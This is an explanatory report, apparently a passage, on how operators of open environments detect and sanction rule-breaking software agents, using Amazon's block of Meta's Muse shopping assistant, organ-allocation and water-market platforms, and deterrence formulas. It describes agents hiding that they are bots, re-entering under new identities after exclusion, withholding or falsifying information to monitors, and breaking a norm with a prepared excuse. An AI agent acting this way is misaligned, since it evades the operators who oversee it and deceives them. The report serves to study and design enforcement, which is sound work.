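# Punishing agents that break the rules of an open environment: when enforcement is possible and what control it requires

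## Norms, sanctions and the operator of an open environment

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal, usually on someone else's behalf. Many agents act on websites whose owners did not build the agents and cannot read their code. The owners set rules for visiting software, and some of that software breaks them. In the early 1990s, computer scientists in the field of normative multi-agent systems began to study what an owner can do about a breach and whether doing it changes anyone's behaviour. Shops now face this question in practice.

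In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, a newly launched AI assistant from Meta that browses shops and places orders for its users. Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency, and had first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. According to The News International's *Can AI agents shop freely online?* (2026), Amazon said Muse broke its rules by not properly identifying itself while browsing and buying.

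Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) require every request from an agent to carry the text "Agent/" followed by the agent's name. The agent must not imitate the rhythm of human typing or get around CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. It must answer truthfully when the site asks whether it is a human or a computer, and it must stay away once Amazon has asked it to. Amazon may also, at its sole discretion, limit any agent by technical means. These rules were still in force in August 2026, according to *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, a record kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas. eBay's terms are stricter and forbid "buy-for-me agents" unless eBay gives permission, a change due to take effect on February 20, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*.

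Muse is the agent. The customer who sends it shopping is its principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Meta is the developer, which builds the agent and may also run it. Amazon is the operator, which in this report means whoever runs the environment rather than the agent. Amazon.com is an open environment because agents built by unrelated parties can enter and leave it without anyone inspecting their code. The demand that agents declare themselves is a norm, a rule about what agents must, may or must not do, which they are able to break. A sanction is a consequence that someone imposes on an agent or its principal because the agent broke a norm. An institution is a set of norms together with the component or body that states, monitors and enforces them. Amazon's agent terms and the staff and software behind them form a small institution.

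Software cannot agree to a contract, so Amazon addresses its agent terms to people and companies. The terms bind anyone who would "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent" on its services, which covers the customer and, at least as written, Meta. Amazon can therefore direct a sanction at the agent's traffic, the customer's account, or the developer.

### An environment with nobody in charge

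On the Web, a client is a program that sends a request and a server is one that answers it. When Muse looks up a price on Amazon, Muse is the client and Amazon's machines are the server. A proxy sits between the two and can read, change or refuse the messages that pass through it. The same program can take different roles, and some newer designs combine client and server in one component, a "servient".

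The protocol that carries these messages does little to help an operator remember who misbehaved. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the standard for Web requests, describes it as stateless, which means that each request can be understood without reference to earlier ones. A shop therefore needs something extra, such as a login, to tell whether today's visitor is the one it turned away yesterday. The name in the request is not enough, because the client writes it and can write anything.

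Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022) explain in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* that web agents cannot be centrally controlled, because they come from different developers and are used across social contexts and jurisdictions. Their running example is a vaccination centre. The centre's own designers wrote the software that guards the freezer and lists eligible patients, and they can change how it works. The assistant that requests an appointment for a patient comes from outside while the system is running. The centre can refuse it a record or a dose and subject it to the centre's norms, but cannot change its program.

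Kampik and colleagues assume that there is no central control and do not argue for this at length. Retailers' behaviour supports the assumption. Amazon banned Muse in the same month that Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other merchants, let it in, as Goswami (2026) reported in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*. No registrar of agents exists to overrule either company. But each company has local control. Requests to Amazon, for example, arrive at its own servers, and Amazon decides how those servers respond. How far this control extends depends on the Web architecture through which the agent's actions pass.

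### Preventing a violation or punishing it

Regimentation means building an environment so that a forbidden action cannot take effect. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, illustrates it with a railway barrier that opens only for a ticket. The railway company could instead leave the platform open and fine passengers whom an inspector catches without tickets. The fine is a sanction, which leaves the forbidden action possible but penalizes it.

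Shops regiment some rules and enforce others by responding to breaches. A shop that accepts orders only from logged-in accounts has regimented that rule, because it rejects any order without an account. The rule that agents must identify themselves is much harder to regiment. Amazon can program its servers to refuse every request that carries an agent's name, but a person's browser also sends requests without such a name. An agent that omits its name therefore breaks the rule and hides the breach at the same time. Amazon has to find undeclared agents by other signs and then respond.

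The literature uses the word "enforcement" inconsistently. *Governing Governance* reserves it for norms that agents can violate, backed by punishment and reward. Kampik and colleagues use it for preventing violations, and use "compliance" where someone checks conduct afterwards. The least confusing usage is that of Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, who apply the word to both and call the two kinds "regimented" and "regulated".

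In 1991, Naftaly Minsky distinguished two forms of regimentation: interception, which controls the messages an agent can send, and compilation, which controls the agent's internal behavior by constraining its program. The operator of an open environment cannot use compilation because it has no access to the agents' code. It can still use interception wherever an agent's messages must pass through something the operator runs.

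Inspectors are sometimes the only option, as with undeclared buyers, but they can be preferable even where a barrier would work. *Governing Governance* notes that hard constraints are not always in the interest of the agents or of the system, and Kampik and colleagues give an example. A physician's software agent must follow a priority order for vaccine doses and may not give one to a close relative. A thawed dose is about to expire, and the only person within reach is a relative. A barrier that made the rule impossible to break would waste the dose. Without one, the agent may conclude that medical ethics favours using the dose over throwing it away, break the rule, and prepare an argument for why it should not be sanctioned.

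The example is invented, and an agent that wanted to favour relatives would offer the same excuse. Letting agents violate norms is therefore useful only if somebody can later tell a good excuse from a bad one. Allowing violations can also help the operator keep norms up to date. Kampik and colleagues observe that norms written in advance lose their relevance in an environment that is always on, because designers cannot foresee every situation. Repeated, well-argued violations give the operator a reason to change an outdated rule, whereas a barrier would keep enforcing it.

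Many researchers in the field add that regimentation restricts the autonomy of agents. This matters to someone designing a society of cooperating programs, but less to a shop, which has no obvious reason to value a visiting bot's freedom. A shop uses sanctions mostly for practical reasons, either because it cannot build a barrier or because it fears that the barrier would also shut out customers.

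### Kinds of sanction

*Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems* (Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account of what can follow a violation. It defines a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with one, that is mainly intended to promote compliance. This definition includes rewards, but an operator facing a rule-breaker is usually concerned with sanctions in the narrower sense of a loss imposed for a breach. Earlier systems for software agents were mostly designed with a single kind of sanction, a fine or a damaged reputation. Nardin and colleagues drew on law, sociology and psychology to cover a wider range, and identified six dimensions of sanctions, set out here with invented examples from a shop.

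| Dimension | Values | Example from a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | A penalty fee punishes; a suspended account incapacitates; an error message that explains how to declare oneself guides |
| Issuer | Formal or informal | The shop acts under its terms; customers warn one another about an assistant |
| Locus | Directed at oneself or at others | The shop lowers its own trust in an agent; the shop closes the customer's account |
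| Mode | Direct or indirect | The shop cancels an order; the shop reports the agent to other shops |
| Polarity | Negative or positive | A block; faster service for declared agents |
| Discernability | Noticeable or unnoticeable | A refusal with a stated reason; pages that silently load more slowly |

Incapacitation looks like regimentation because both make a violation impossible. Nardin and colleagues distinguish them by time and cause, since regimentation applies always and to everyone, while incapacitation applies to one party, for a bounded period, in response to something that party did. In their energy market example, a regulator may punish a failing power company by fining it between 1 and 5% of its monthly profit, or incapacitate a broker by barring it from signing new contracts for up to 30 days. Amazon's block on Muse is incapacitation like the broker's suspension, except that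 Amazon announced no end date.

### From detecting a violation to revising the rule

Nardin and colleagues also extend an earlier four-stage scheme for sanctioning (detect the violation, determine the sanction, apply it, assess its effect) and assign the work to five roles. One body may fill all five, or many agents may share them. The roles draw on two stores of information. *De Jure* holds the norms and sanctions, and links each violation to the sanctions that may follow it. *De Facto* records the violations observed, the sanctions applied and their results.

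The Detector watches the environment and determines whether an action falls under a norm and, if so, whether it complies. Nardin and colleagues acknowledge that a Detector generally sees only part of the environment, because the environment is large and complex, some communications are confidential, and it can be impossible to identify who performed an action. An undeclared shopping agent exploits the difficulty of identifying who acted.

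The Evaluator uses the rules and the record to decide whether a sanction is due and which one. In the example, John and Joseph belong to an energy-selling group and lose money when their neighbour Mary's badly serviced solar panel fails. John has dealt with Mary before, treats the failure as an exception and does nothing. Joseph has no history with her, looks at what others usually do in such cases, and decides to tell people that she is unreliable. Both responses to the violation are permissible. Most of the earlier systems the paper reviews could not represent John's choice, because violations triggered penalties automatically.

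The Executor carries out the sanction. For gossip, the Executor and the Evaluator can be the same person. A formal sanction may need a separate party with the power to act, as when a judge passes sentence and the prison service holds the convict. A shop can close an account by itself but needs a court to award it damages, and some site operators have gone to court against shopping agents.

The Controller records the sanction and tracks the target's later behaviour to learn whether the sanction worked. Joseph checks whether his warnings have kept others from dealing with Mary, and rates that kind of sanction higher or lower accordingly. The Legislator then revises the existing norms and sanctions based on this record.

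In an open environment, the Controller's task is the difficult one. If a shop blocks an agent and the agent's requests stop, the agent may have left, or it may have returned as what looks like a different agent. A Controller that depends on the same Detector cannot tell these cases apart and would record a success in both.

The model is conceptual. Nardin and colleagues demonstrated it by working through their energy market on paper, and left formalisation and experiments to later work. Yan and colleagues have since turned part of it into a programming language, in which sanctions are separate rules that a norm can invoke. Their small example covers both excuses and the policing of enforcers in a few lines of code. An agent named alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline, and no emergency excuses her, the program creates a fine. A second norm obliges another agent,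 bob, to apply the fine within two seconds, and if he fails, the sanction is his removal from the system. The design assumes, though, that the agents have a built-in mechanism for reading norms, which the operator of an open environment cannot count on.

### Deterrence and containment

Sanctions can reduce harm in two different ways, and their effects are easy to confuse. Deterrence prevents violations because the agent or its principal expects to lose by them. It may act on the sanctioned party, as when a fined energy broker sets up internal controls, or on others who see the fine and adopt similar controls to avoid one. Containment limits the harm a violator can do, whether or not its behaviour changes. Incapacitation is the obvious means, but a cap on how many orders one account may place in an hour also contains harm, and it applies even when no violation has occurred.

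Amazon's block contains Muse if it keeps Muse out, even if Meta doesn't change how Muse behaves. It deters if it leads Meta to make Muse declare itself, or if another developer who hears about the block builds an agent that does so from the start. A drop in undeclared traffic at Amazon could result from containment or deterrence. Better evidence of deterrence would be the behavior of agents that Amazon never blocked, or of Muse after Amazon lifted the block.

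A shop that quietly serves slow pages to a suspected bot may contain it fairly well but will do little to deter it. As Nardin and colleagues note, a target cannot easily connect an unnoticeable sanction with the act that caused it. An explicit refusal can deter, but the violator also learns from it that its disguise has failed.

Operators of agent environments can often punish an agent only by excluding it. *Governance by Design* (2026), a proposal for institutions to govern agents across the Internet, lists three limits of enforcement among the problems to solve: an agent is either visible or hidden, operators cannot deter it without excluding it, and it can break the rules repeatedly at no economic cost. The paper recommends graduated sanctions tied to membership. Whether these would do better depends on whether members have anything to lose that a newcomer lacks.

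### What a sanction needs

The process model, together with the problem of the violator who comes back, suggests four conditions that any sanction has to meet.

1. Someone sees the violation. The operator, or a party that reports to it, must observe the act and recognise it as a breach. For an undeclared buyer this means telling a program from a person.
2. Someone attributes it. Attribution is the linking of an observed violation to a particular agent, principal or developer. A famous product makes this easy, and Amazon could put its request to Meta by name. A script that one customer runs at home offers no such address.
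3. The operator can impose a loss. It must control something that the violator wants, such as access, an account, a deposit or a good name. In the energy example a broker let down by its supplier would like to switch, but cannot, because no other company in the region can supply the power. All it can do is fall back on its contract and sue.
4. The violator cannot cheaply escape the loss. The usual escape is re-entry, the return of a sanctioned agent under a new identity. If a new account costs nothing, closing the old one takes almost nothing away.

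A fifth condition for deterrence is that the agent or its principal responds to the prospect of loss. Kampik and colleagues distinguish agents that are unaware of norms from agents that decide whether to comply by considering their goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Only the second kind can be deterred directly. If an agent is unaware of norms, the threat has to influence a person instead, either the principal, who might stop using the agent, or the developer, who might rewrite it. That person has to learn of the sanction and care about it.

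This list is provisional, since a formal model or an experiment could show that a condition is weaker than it looks or that one is missing. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. An operator that catches one violation in ten may still deter violators if the loss it imposes is large enough, and a new identity that is only slightly hard to obtain may be enough to discourage a violator who stood to gain little.

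## What each Web architecture lets an operator punish

Amazon can refuse Muse a page because Muse has to ask Amazon's servers for it. Rules about what agents do with one another are harder for an operator to enforce, because two agents can exchange messages that never reach the operator. *Governing Agents on the Web* (Charpenay, Baldoni and colleagues, 2023) examines this case. It treats an institution as a piece of Web software that can be built as a server, a proxy or a servient, and compares these designs on three abilities: changing norms while the agents are running, keeping a record of what agents have done (called statefulness), and imposing sanctions.

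The paper is labelled "Blue Sky Ideas". Charpenay and colleagues argue from how Web components work and report no implementation or measurements. Their example, the allocation of donated organs, is detailed enough to test the argument.

### A rule about organ offers

The example comes from Carrel, a platform for Spanish hospitals that Vázquez-Salceda, Cortés and colleagues described in *The organ allocation process* in 2003. A surgeon enters a request, and the hospital's software creates an agent that searches the platform for a suitable organ or tissue. Spain's national transplant organisation and its Catalan counterpart own the platform and observe what happens there. In the original design, the hospitals' agents could not break the platform's conventions. Charpenay and colleagues let agents break them and simplify the procedure. A hospital's agent sends its request to other hospitals'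 agents, each agent answers with an offer, and the requesting agent confirms or rejects each offer.

The norm is that a hospital must not accept an organ if it has already been offered a better match. In symbols, confirming an offer *o₂* is a violation if the hospital already holds an offer *o₁* for the same request with *q(o₂) < q(o₁)*, where *q* is match quality under the institution's criteria. Suppose a hospital in Girona needs a kidney. Tarragona offers one with *q* = 0.9, Lleida then offers one with *q* = 0.7, and Girona's agent confirms Lleida's offer.

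The sanction is the loss of a certificate. Charpenay and colleagues represent it as a power that the institution holds over each hospital. The institution gains this power when the hospital registers, may use it once the hospital has broken the norm, and decertifies the hospital by using it. A decertified hospital could still ask for organs and receive offers, but it could not accept any, because an agent needs a certificate to answer an offer. The power is weaker than an automatic penalty because the institution may choose not to use it, for example if Girona turns out to have a good excuse.

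Before a breach can be punished, someone has to notice it, which requires comparing two offers. Charpenay and colleagues write the norm in a formal language for a monitoring program. Once the program has a record of a request and an offer, it registers a violation if the hospital confirms a worse offer for that request. It therefore needs both offers, their match qualities and the confirmation. If the hospitals deal with one another directly, only Girona has all of this information, because Tarragona knows only that it offered a 0.9 kidney and Lleida knows only that Girona accepted a 0.7 one.

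Charpenay and colleagues first assume that the transplant authorities can see everything the agents do, as they can when hospitals send their requests through the authorities' staff. But in some of the architectures they later discuss, the authorities cannot see everything.

Timing also limits what a sanction can achieve. According to Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, a kidney stays usable outside the body for 15 to 18 hours and a heart for 4 to 5. A sanction imposed a week later may still change how Girona behaves in future, but surgeons will already have transplanted the kidney.

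### Norms in the program and norms on a page

An institution does not have to be a Web component. Developers can instead write the norm into every agent. Girona's agent then has no way to confirm the worse kidney, and the institution can certify the agent once, before it starts running. Such an institution cannot sanction anyone while the system runs, and it does not need to, according to *Agents on the Web* (Boissier, Ciortea and colleagues, 2023), the report of the seminar from which the analysis grew. In an open environment, however, Girona's programmers can leave the rule out, and the institution would neither learn of the breach nor be able to respond. Changing the rule is also difficult, because it may require modifying all the agents at the same time.

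With a read-only server, the institution publishes its norms at a Web address and agents fetch them from time to time, so it can revise them whenever it likes. Amazon publishes its rules for agents in much the same way. The institution could also deny certificates to agents that have not fetched the latest version. Girona's agent would then have the current rule but could still ignore it. The server receives no offers or confirmations, so the institution has no record of the 0.7 kidney to act on.

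### Refusing a certificate

A read-write server accepts information as well as providing it, so it can keep a record. In this design it also issues the certificates. If each hospital had one permanent certificate, its agent would never need to contact the server again, and the server would have no record of its decisions. Charpenay and colleagues therefore suggest a certificate that covers one agent's answer to one offer. Girona's agent then has to request a certificate for every decision, which gives the server a history of its requests. If the agent requests a certificate to reject Tarragona's kidney and then another to confirm Lleida's, the server can refuse the second request.

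This approach has two weaknesses. First, the certificate names an offer by its identifier, and Charpenay and colleagues do not explain how the server gets information about the quality of the match. Second, Girona could leave Tarragona's offer unanswered and have its agent request a certificate only for Lleida's kidney. The server would then have no evidence of a better offer. The institution could close this gap by requiring hospitals to register every offer they make, but it would then depend on the donor hospitals as well. Charpenay and colleagues acknowledge that the server has no information about how the agents negotiate.

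The refusal can also come before or after a violation. If the server withholds the certificate for the 0.7 kidney, the confirmation cannot go ahead and no violation takes place. This is regimentation, although Charpenay and colleagues call it a sanction. If the institution discovers a violation later, perhaps because Tarragona complains, it can refuse Girona's future requests, which is a sanction in the ordinary sense. If the institution only blocked bad confirmations, hospitals would have little reason to stop attempting them, because they would lose nothing by trying and would succeed whenever the server's record was incomplete.

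### Putting a proxy between the agents

If the hospitals' agents send all their messages through a proxy, both offers and the confirmation pass through it, so Girona can no longer hide the better offer by ignoring it. The proxy can add a certificate to a well-behaved agent's messages, and it can turn a confirmation into a rejection. When Girona's agent confirms the 0.7 kidney, Lleida's agent receives a rejection, and Girona learns of the change when Lleida acknowledges the rejection. The institution has then reacted before the kidney leaves Lleida. Operators already use content delivery networks, which relay traffic between many websites and their visitors, as proxies.

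Acting this quickly is risky, because if Girona has already turned Tarragona down and the proxy then cancels Girona's acceptance of Lleida's offer, the patient may get neither kidney. Girona may also have had a good reason for its choice. Ashlagi and Roth point out in *Out of Sequence Offers* that organs deteriorate while hospitals consider offers, so efficiency sometimes requires raising the chance of reaching a patient who will accept the organ in time. Doctors can also disagree about whether an organ is fit for transplantation. In *Extending CARREL’s Architecture for Agents to Argue over the Viability*, Tolchinsky, Cortés and colleagues extended Carrel so that agents could debate this, in the hope of making more organs available. A proxy that cancels the confirmation at once leaves no time for such a debate. It could instead deliver the message and let the institution decide on a sanction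 afterwards, but it would then lose its main advantage over a server.

### An institution that is one of the agents

An institution built as a servient is an agent with the same status as the hospitals' agents. It can both answer and send requests, so it can ask Tarragona and Lleida what they offered, but neither has to answer truthfully, or at all. If the institution establishes that Girona broke the rule, it can announce that Girona has lost its certificate, but this has an effect only if other hospitals then stop dealing with Girona. All this happens after the confirmation, and how long after depends on how soon somebody asks or complains.

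According to Charpenay and colleagues, a different benefit of this arrangement is that it makes the institution itself accountable. A hospital that does not receive an organ in time can question the institution and dispute its version of the facts, which may lead to revised norms. Who should oversee an institution that can punish is a separate problem, and it becomes more pressing as the institution gains control.

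### What the component guarantees

Charpenay and colleagues summarise their analysis in a table. A tick means the constraints on the component guarantee the ability. A question mark means the ability depends on how the agents are organised, not on the component. Norms fixed at design time have no row because they involve no component.

| Institution built as | Changing norms | Keeping a record | Sanctioning |
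|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only server | ✓ | | |
| Read-write server | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Proxy | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Servient | ✓ | ? | ? |

The cell for sanctioning by a read-write server is empty, although the text of the paper describes such a sanction. Charpenay and colleagues do not comment on the mismatch, but their definition of a tick suggests an explanation. The server can always refuse Girona a certificate, but this hurts Girona only if Lleida's agent rejects confirmations without one, and a read-write server does not by itself ensure that it will. If this explanation is right, a question mark would fit the cell better than a blank.

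The proxy's tick is also conditional, because a proxy can stop only the messages that agents send through it, and two hospitals that know each other's addresses may be able to go around it. The proxy therefore works only if the network gives agents no other route, just as the certificate server works only if the other hospitals demand certificates.

A shop is in a stronger position than the transplant authorities because it owns what the visiting agent wants. Charpenay and colleagues observe that servers hold the effective power on the Web because they can hide information and redirect or reject requests. Amazon can punish Muse without a third party's cooperation by having its server refuse Muse a product page or a checkout. An ordinary read-write server is therefore enough to punish an agent if it can recognise the agent and supplies what the agent wants.

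### When agents deal with each other directly

Certificates rely on the other hospitals for enforcement. Lleida has to ask for Girona's certificate, check that it is genuine (digital signatures can help) and turn Girona away if it has none. Lleida has little reason to do this when it only wants its kidney to be used. The institution could threaten to decertify any hospital that deals with a decertified one, but it would then also have to detect those dealings, and two hospitals that both gain from a transaction are unlikely to report it.

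Charpenay and colleagues argue that an operator can loosen a tight arrangement much more easily than it can tighten a loose one when agents misbehave. Their argument relies on hypermedia controls, the links and forms through which a Web page presents a visitor with its next possible actions. An agent that follows these controls does not need to know in advance which component it will deal with next, so a proxy can redirect it to a certificate server while the system is running. The agents can then talk directly, but once they do, no component sits between them to redirect them back. Bringing in a proxy would mean re-engineering all the agents. The operator would have to rely on their developers for that, and the developer of a rule-breaking agent has the least reason to help.

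However, Charpenay and colleagues also state that a proxy could replace the certificate server in the organ example without changing the agents' behaviour. The two claims are compatible if the hospitals' agents find one another through links that the institution supplies, because the institution could then point those links to the proxy. Agents that had stored one another's addresses would keep using them. An institution could also recentralise by using other power it has over the hospitals. For example, the transplant authorities might refuse to put a hospital's patients on the national waiting list until its agent used the proxy, which would give the hospitals a reason to pay for the re-engineering.

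### Several servers instead of one

Charpenay and colleagues also consider a federation, in which several institutional servers share the work with none at the centre. They warn that sanctions may then come late, but do not estimate the delay. In the organ example, a delay could arise if Girona's agent asks the Catalan server for a certificate to reject the 0.9 kidney and the national server for one to confirm the 0.7 kidney. Each server has only half of the evidence until they compare records. Similarly, a hospital that loses its certificate on one server could continue on the other until that server received the update. Checking each other's records before issuing any certificate would avoid the problem but slow every decision.

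Research on mediators, programs that stand between agents and check their messages against a set of rules, describes the same trade-off in more detail. In *Enhancing the Environment with a Law-Governed Service for Monitoring and Enforcing Behavior*, Paes, Carvalho and colleagues (2007) present a mediator called M-Law. It intercepts each message and delivers it if the rules allow. Otherwise it blocks the message and applies whatever consequence the rules specify. They kept M-Law centralised because a single mediator can apply system-wide rules without reconciling several records or dealing with disagreements between clocks, although it may become a bottleneck. They tested it with ten agents and one mediator on a prototype of part of the Brazilian central bank's system for settling trades in government securities. The real system had 4,900 participants in December 2004, so the trial is little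 evidence of how M-Law would perform at full size.

Paes and colleagues contrast their design with two others. In one, several mediators apply a common set of rules and must exchange further messages after each agent's message to keep their records consistent. In the other, Naftaly Minsky's "law-governed interaction", each agent has its own controller, which checks that agent's messages using only that agent's history. Minsky's design scales well as long as each rule can be applied using one agent's history, but a rule that requires an overall view brings back the problem of keeping records consistent.

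The rule about organ offers is local. Girona receives both offers and sends the confirmation, so a controller attached to its agent would have all the evidence without consulting anyone. A federation of certificate servers could get some of the same benefit by assigning each hospital to one server, if each hospital had to report every offer it received. But under a rule that capped the number of kidneys going to one region, whether Girona may accept a kidney would depend on what other hospitals had just accepted. The speed a federation loses therefore depends partly on the rule it enforces.

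### Governors and the limits of filtering

Electronic institutions control messages about as tightly as possible. They are software versions of settings such as auction houses, where every activity follows a fixed script. In *AMELI*, Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) presented a program that can run any such institution from a written specification. They designed it for agents that were written by unknown parties and may be self-interested or even fraudulent. The agents never interact directly. Each has a "governor", a component of the institution that passes on only the messages the script permits at that moment.

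One of their illustrations resembles the organ rule. In an auction with many buyers and sellers, the institution can require buyers to accept only the lowest offer once a round has closed. If a buyer's agent tries to accept a higher one, the attempt has no effect. With governors of this kind, Girona's confirmation of the 0.7 kidney would never reach Lleida, so the institution would not need a sanction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a related approach for agents built on language models, in which technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents mediate how they interact with their surroundings.

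Even inside the platform, a governor can stop a message but cannot make an agent send one. AMELI keeps a list of each agent's outstanding obligations, but an agent that owes a payment can stay silent, and the institution then needs a way to penalize silence. A governor also cannot tell whether a permitted message is true. Charpenay and colleagues mention that hospitals may be tempted to give the authorities false information to improve their chances of finding a donor. If Girona misdescribed its patient so that the 0.7 kidney scored 0.95, its confirmation would appear to any governor or proxy to comply with the rule.

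### Selling the same water twice

Some conduct never passes through the platform. Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, ran into this problem with mWater, a simulated market in which Spanish farmers and other users trade water rights. mWater runs on AMELI, so governors filter what the agents do. Users may draw water only if they own the right to it or have bought the use of it. They must register each transfer within fifteen days and wait for the river basin authority to approve it. But a local rule leaves it to the two parties to start the registration.

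In an example from Criado and colleagues, a seller transfers a water right to a first buyer for a certain period, and neither of them registers the deal, so nothing in the system marks the right as taken. The seller then sells it to a second buyer for an overlapping period. The second buyer registers the purchase and obtains approval. No one discovers the problem until the second buyer finds no water on the first day because the first buyer is already using it.

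Criado and colleagues add a grievance procedure for such cases. The second buyer files a complaint against the first, and the platform summons both buyers and the seller. They can negotiate, with or without a mediator, or go to a jury whose decision is binding. In the example, the second buyer chooses the jury, and the first buyer produces the unregistered agreement in defence. The jury finds that the seller and the first buyer failed to register their deal and that the seller sold the same right twice, so it sanctions both of them.

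The platform's designers could have programmed the governors to block the second sale, because both deals took place at the platform's own trading tables. Criado and colleagues left this gap open on purpose to model a loophole that they say people use in Spain, where nobody can monitor every negotiation. Water use is harder to monitor because it happens at a physical extraction point, where no governor can observe it unless somebody installs a meter and connects it to the platform.

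A grievance procedure relies on the victim to report a violation that the operator cannot observe. This works in mWater because a buyer who has paid for water notices when none arrives. The organ example has no obvious complainant. Lleida has placed its kidney, Tarragona can offer its own to another hospital, and Girona's patient may never learn that a better match was available. The victim must also be able to name the other party. Criado and colleagues say that every agent must be uniquely identifiable and that their approach cannot deal with anonymous agents. They also call their solution incomplete because it still lacks developed methods for arbitration, trust and argument.

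### Sanctioning from a stream of events

The same group then designed a system that lets agents act and sanctions them afterwards. *A Distributed Architecture for Enforcing Norms in Open MAS* (multi-agent systems), by Criado, Argente and colleagues (2012), describes the system, which is built on Magentix, a platform for agents from different developers. The platform and the agents publish events, which are short records of what happened, when, and who or what produced the record. Other components subscribe to the kinds of event they need. Criado and colleagues argue that this takes fewer messages than inspecting all communication, but they give no measurements.

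In this system a norm has seven parts, and the organ rule fits them fairly easily.

| Part of the norm | The organ rule in this form |
|---|---|
| Obligation or prohibition | Prohibition |
| Role it applies to | Hospitals requesting organs |
| Event that activates it | A hospital receives an offer |
| Event that ends it | The hospital's request closes |
| Conduct it concerns | Confirming a worse offer for the same request |
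| Sanction | Withdrawal of the certificate |
| Reward | None |

When Tarragona's offer arrives, a Norm Manager activates the rule for that request and announces that it is in force. A Norm Enforcer then subscribes to the events that would reveal a breach. When Girona confirms Lleida's kidney, the Enforcer applies the sanction and publishes a notice of it, so that other agents can take it into account when they choose partners. These steps are automatic and could be very fast, but they happen after the confirmation has gone through. Unlike the proxy, the institution therefore cannot stop this transaction, though it can still punish Girona for it.

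The Enforcer can respond only to events that reach it. The platform generates some of these events, but information specific to an application, such as the condition of an organ, may come from the agents, and a dishonest agent can leave it out. Criado and colleagues left conduct outside the platform for future work.

An agent might leave to avoid its duties, so the Enforcer sanctions any agent that voluntarily gives up its role while an obligation is unfulfilled. This deters agents only if the sanction can still affect them after they leave, for instance through a deposit that the platform holds. The published procedure is more lenient when an agent has broken a prohibition. When an agent leaves its role, the Enforcer deletes the entries that tie it to the role's norms, including any mark of a violation. If the agent takes up the role again, even under the same name, the Enforcer opens new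 entries without the mark.

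## Formal models of when punishment deters

Whether a sanction deters is partly a matter of arithmetic, which an agent's principal can do before deciding whether to break a rule.

### The basic condition

Suppose a shop limits each customer to two units of a scarce games console, and a reseller considers sending an agent to buy more. The extra consoles would bring the reseller a gain of *b*. With probability *p* the shop catches the agent and identifies the reseller behind it. It then excludes the reseller, who loses everything the shop's custom would have been worth in future. Call that loss *L*. On average the violation costs the reseller *p* times *L*, so punishment deters if

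*pL* > *b*.

If the reseller gains *b* = 10 from a violation, is caught with probability *p* = 0.2 and loses *L* = 60 when caught, its expected loss is 12, so it does better to comply. The shop deters the reseller even though it misses four violations in five, because the loss is six times the gain. Any detection rate above one in six would be enough.

Exclusion hurts less if the reseller can open a new account. If a new identity costs *c*, an excluded reseller will either stay away and lose *L* or pay *c* and return, whichever is cheaper. The condition becomes

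*p* × min(*L*, *c*) > *b*.

With *c* = 3, the expected loss falls from 12 to 0.6. Over ten violations, the shop catches the reseller about twice, and the reseller gains 100 and spends about 6 on new accounts.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) includes in the cost *c* the burden of rebuilding a business under the new name, as well as registering it. Both parts are tiny in some places, such as ERC-8004, a set of public registries on blockchains where anyone can list or rate an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 170,000 agents registered there in the registries' first few months. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains studied, so a violator can replace its good reputation almost as cheaply as its name. Between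 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake accounts.

### Detection, deposits and entry fees

The shop could try to catch more violators, take a deposit that it keeps after a violation, or charge for every new account. The table applies each measure to the reseller, whose gain is still 10.

| Situation | Detection rate | Loss when caught | Expected loss |
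|---|---|---|---|
| No way to return | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| New identity costs 3 | 20% | 3 | 0.6 |
| Same, but the shop catches every violation | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| New identity costs 3, plus a deposit of 50 | 20% | 53 | 10.6 |
| New identity costs 3, plus an entry fee of 50 | 20% | 53 | 10.6 |

Better detection alone cannot make the sanction deter the reseller, because the reseller loses only 3 even if it is punished every time. Detection helps more if the shop can also cancel the orders it catches, since the reseller then keeps its gain only when it is not caught. To deter the reseller, the shop would then have to catch more than 77% of violations, which is demanding but possible.

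The deposit and the fee have the same effect in the table, but an honest customer eventually gets the deposit back. Once a new identity costs more than 60, an excluded reseller stays away, so raising the fee further adds nothing, while a deposit can usefully be set higher. However, somebody has to decide when a customer forfeits a deposit. Fees need no such authority, which Friedman and Resnick (2001) count as an advantage in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. This advantage is small for a shop that already decides whom to exclude.

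Whoever decides whether to punish will sometimes be wrong. *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for learning agents that put up deposits, shows that a deposit deters cheating only to the extent that cheats are more likely to be punished than honest agents. If the shop in the deposit example wrongly punishes 5% of honest purchases, cheating adds only 0.15 × 53, or about 8, to the reseller's expected loss, so the reseller cheats. An operator with a poor detector may therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from demanding larger deposits.

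Large deposits are also expensive to lock up. The prototype of *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for an economy of agents, could deter only violations worth about ten cents. For high-risk work, the paper recommends a deposit of about $324,000, which would cost an agent's owner roughly $89 a day in forgone returns. It acknowledges that only participants with cheap capital could afford such work and suggests that smaller participants pool their deposits. But pooling also spreads the loss, so a violator risks only its own share unless the pool can recover the rest from it.

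### Who has to mind the loss

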